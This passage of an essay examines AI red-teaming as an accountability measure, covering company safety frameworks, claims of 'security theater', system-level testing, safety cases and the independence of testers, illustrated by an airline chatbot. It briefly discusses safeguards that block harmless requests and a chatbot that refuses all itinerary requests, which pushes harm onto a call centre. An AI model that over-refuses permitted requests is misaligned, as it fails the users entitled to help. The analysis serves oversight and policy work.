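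Other companies' promises vary. In its survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, counted twelve companies with published policies. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on AI risks, compared several of these policies. It noted that Meta's policy listed examples of safeguards without committing to a fixed set, and that the measures in xAI's policy didn't correspond to the danger threshold the company had set.

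*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) observes that new laws increasingly treat these frameworks as a way to hold companies accountable. That gives companies a reason to write them vaguely. If the law obliges a company to keep its published promises, it takes on far less legal risk by promising to test "appropriately" than by promising to test for 2,000 hours.

The generative AI profile from NIST, the US standards institute, suggests red-teaming among many other measures, but no company has to follow it. When NIST drafted separate guidance on misuse, CDT (2024), a digital-rights group, asked it to recommend that red teams work in realistic deployment settings. The group also wanted developers to tell business customers how uncertain it was that the test results would apply to their products. The airline would benefit from such a warning because it rents its model from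 a supplier whose red team never saw the refund software.

OpenAI's leaders have suggested going further by requiring companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time a model is about to cross a set capability threshold, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report from 1 December. They argue that common standards would keep cautious companies from falling behind less cautious ones. The proposal does not specify who would enforce the requirement.

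### The charge of theatre

Feffer and Sinha based their warning about "security theater" partly on six red-teaming exercises from the early years of generative AI. These included tests of GPT-4, Bing Chat and two versions of Claude, and a public event at the DEF CON hackers' conference. All six found problematic behaviour, and none ended in a decision not to release the model.

Red-teaming exercises often had aims as broad as finding "harmful" behaviour and didn't define failure, which made it hard for a system to fail. Specific examples were published in only half of the cases. Companies usually disclosed what they paid crowdworkers but not what they spent on experts. They also said little about repairs, so outsiders often couldn't tell whether anyone had fixed the problems.

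The research literature was also biased toward disputed risks. Feffer and Sinha sorted 104 papers by the kind of risk they studied. Of these, 69 dealt with risks on which people disagree, such as what counts as hate speech. Only 19 dealt solely with risks that almost everyone condemns, such as leaks of private data. A model can therefore do well in many published tests that have little bearing on the worst harms.

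Defenders of red-teaming can reply that a company that repairs what its testers find has no need to cancel the release, so six releases in six cases don't prove that companies ignored the findings. Feffer and Sinha acknowledge that every exercise uncovered harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. They drew their cases from public reports, so companies may have done more in private.

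Developers have since held models back. In its November post, OpenAI gives GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model that it withheld because it needed more time to meet the company's safety standards. This only partly answers the claim that testing never stops a release, because those standards also cover how a model behaves when nobody is attacking it. The decision therefore doesn't show that a company would withhold a model because of jailbreaks alone.

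Disclosure has improved less evenly. Anthropic reported much more about the testers' effort and the system's failures in its classifier papers than OpenAI did in its account of AISI's work in 2025. Companies usually publish such results in a system card, which describes a model's tests and safeguards at release. The Future of Life Institute found in late 2025 that Meta's card for Llama 4 Maverick was out of date.

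GovAI recommends that companies report how easily testers got past the safeguards, what the model could still do once they had, and how many harmless requests the safeguards blocked. It also recommends separate results for each way a company offers the model, because the company may protect its public chatbot better than the version it sells to businesses. Feffer and Sinha would also have companies report the important risks that nobody tested.

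A company can keep successful attacks secret and still publish how many flaws remain unfixed, how serious they are and why it released the model anyway. The charge that red-teaming is done for show is hardest to rebut when companies leave these facts out, because careful and careless companies then publish much the same document.

Feffer and Sinha also wrote a list of questions for organisers. Before the exercise, organisers should decide how much risk they will tolerate. Afterwards, they should record who is responsible for each repair, what holds that person to account, and how to check that the repair works. The airline's head of security could answer these questions on one page.

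### Failures outside the model

Majumdar and colleagues argue that most red-teaming is too narrow and propose doing it at two levels. One team would attack the model, and another would examine the whole project across seven stages, from the first idea to the system's retirement. They want the second team to include lawyers, managers and specialists in the product's field, and to look at the company's incentives as well as its software.

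For example, suppose the airline's chatbot now refuses every itinerary request without a code, and passengers who can't receive one have to phone the call centre. Staff there earn a bonus for short calls, so they often skip the security questions when a caller sounds upset. The chatbot passes every test, but when it refuses the man looking for his former partner, he phones the call centre instead, sounds upset and gets her flight number.

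Majumdar and colleagues also warn that red-teaming becomes "performative" unless the organisation ranks the findings, fixes them and checks that the fixes haven't caused new problems. They don't expect red-teaming to solve everything. Their proposal to examine all seven stages is persuasive but expensive, and a small company may have to choose between doing that and attacking the finished product. They offer no trial showing that examining every stage prevents more harm.

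Their objection also applies to the example safety case. Clymer and colleagues look beyond the model, counting bans and identity checks as well as its refusals. But they also claim that the company will correct a dangerous release within a month and that it will keep its safeguards in place. The main evidence for both claims is procedures the company wrote for itself, and no tester has tried to find out whether its managers would withdraw a profitable product.

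The AI Security Institute accepts this point about safety cases in general, saying that a complete one would also argue that the organisation has a sound safety culture and properly trained staff. Evidence about culture is hard to obtain and can go out of date quickly. In August 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) described a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI said the team remained. An outsider reading a safety case that relied on that team could not easily have told who was right.

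### Who pays and admits the testers

A developer's influence over its testers can affect what they recommend as well as what they find. Feffer and Sinha point out that an internal team may never recommend blocking a release, because doing so would go against its members' interests. Outside testers are freer to recommend this but usually can't block a release themselves. In one survey that Feffer and Sinha cite, 98 per cent of respondents at leading AI labs agreed that labs should commission external red teams before deploying powerful models.

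Clymer and colleagues try to correct testers' incentives through pay. Their testers own no shares in the developer, because shareholders lose money if the launch is delayed. Contractors get a flat wage plus a bonus that grows with the risk they demonstrate, and bounty hunters get paid only for successful attacks. The developer drops contractors who do much worse than the rest.

These rules give testers good reasons to try hard, but the company still controls the budget. A contractor who wants to be rehired next year may hesitate to embarrass the client, even when offered a bonus. The threat of dismissal could also discourage testers from searching for new kinds of attack.

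Government institutes don't depend on developers for money, but they need developers to give them access. AISI and its US counterpart tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards under voluntary agreements. IAPS (2024), a policy research organisation, told NIST that third-party testing and audits give the public more reliable information than a developer's own tests. This is probably true only if the third party can report unwelcome results.

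In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI says it "may" ask independent evaluators and other experts to test safeguards or advise on a release, but does not commit to doing so. METR (2025) has written a sample framework for an imaginary developer, drawn mainly from the EU Code. An early version has separate headings for independent external assessors and open-ended red-teaming.

Financial auditing suggests that testers paid by the company can still produce a reliable result. Companies pay their auditors, but auditors work to standards the client didn't write and can refuse to approve the accounts. A red team could have similar protection if its contract guaranteed the agreed access until the end of the test and let it publish its overall verdict without the developer's approval. The airline could offer its outside testers those terms now. It would then have to explain publicly any decision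 to launch against their advice.
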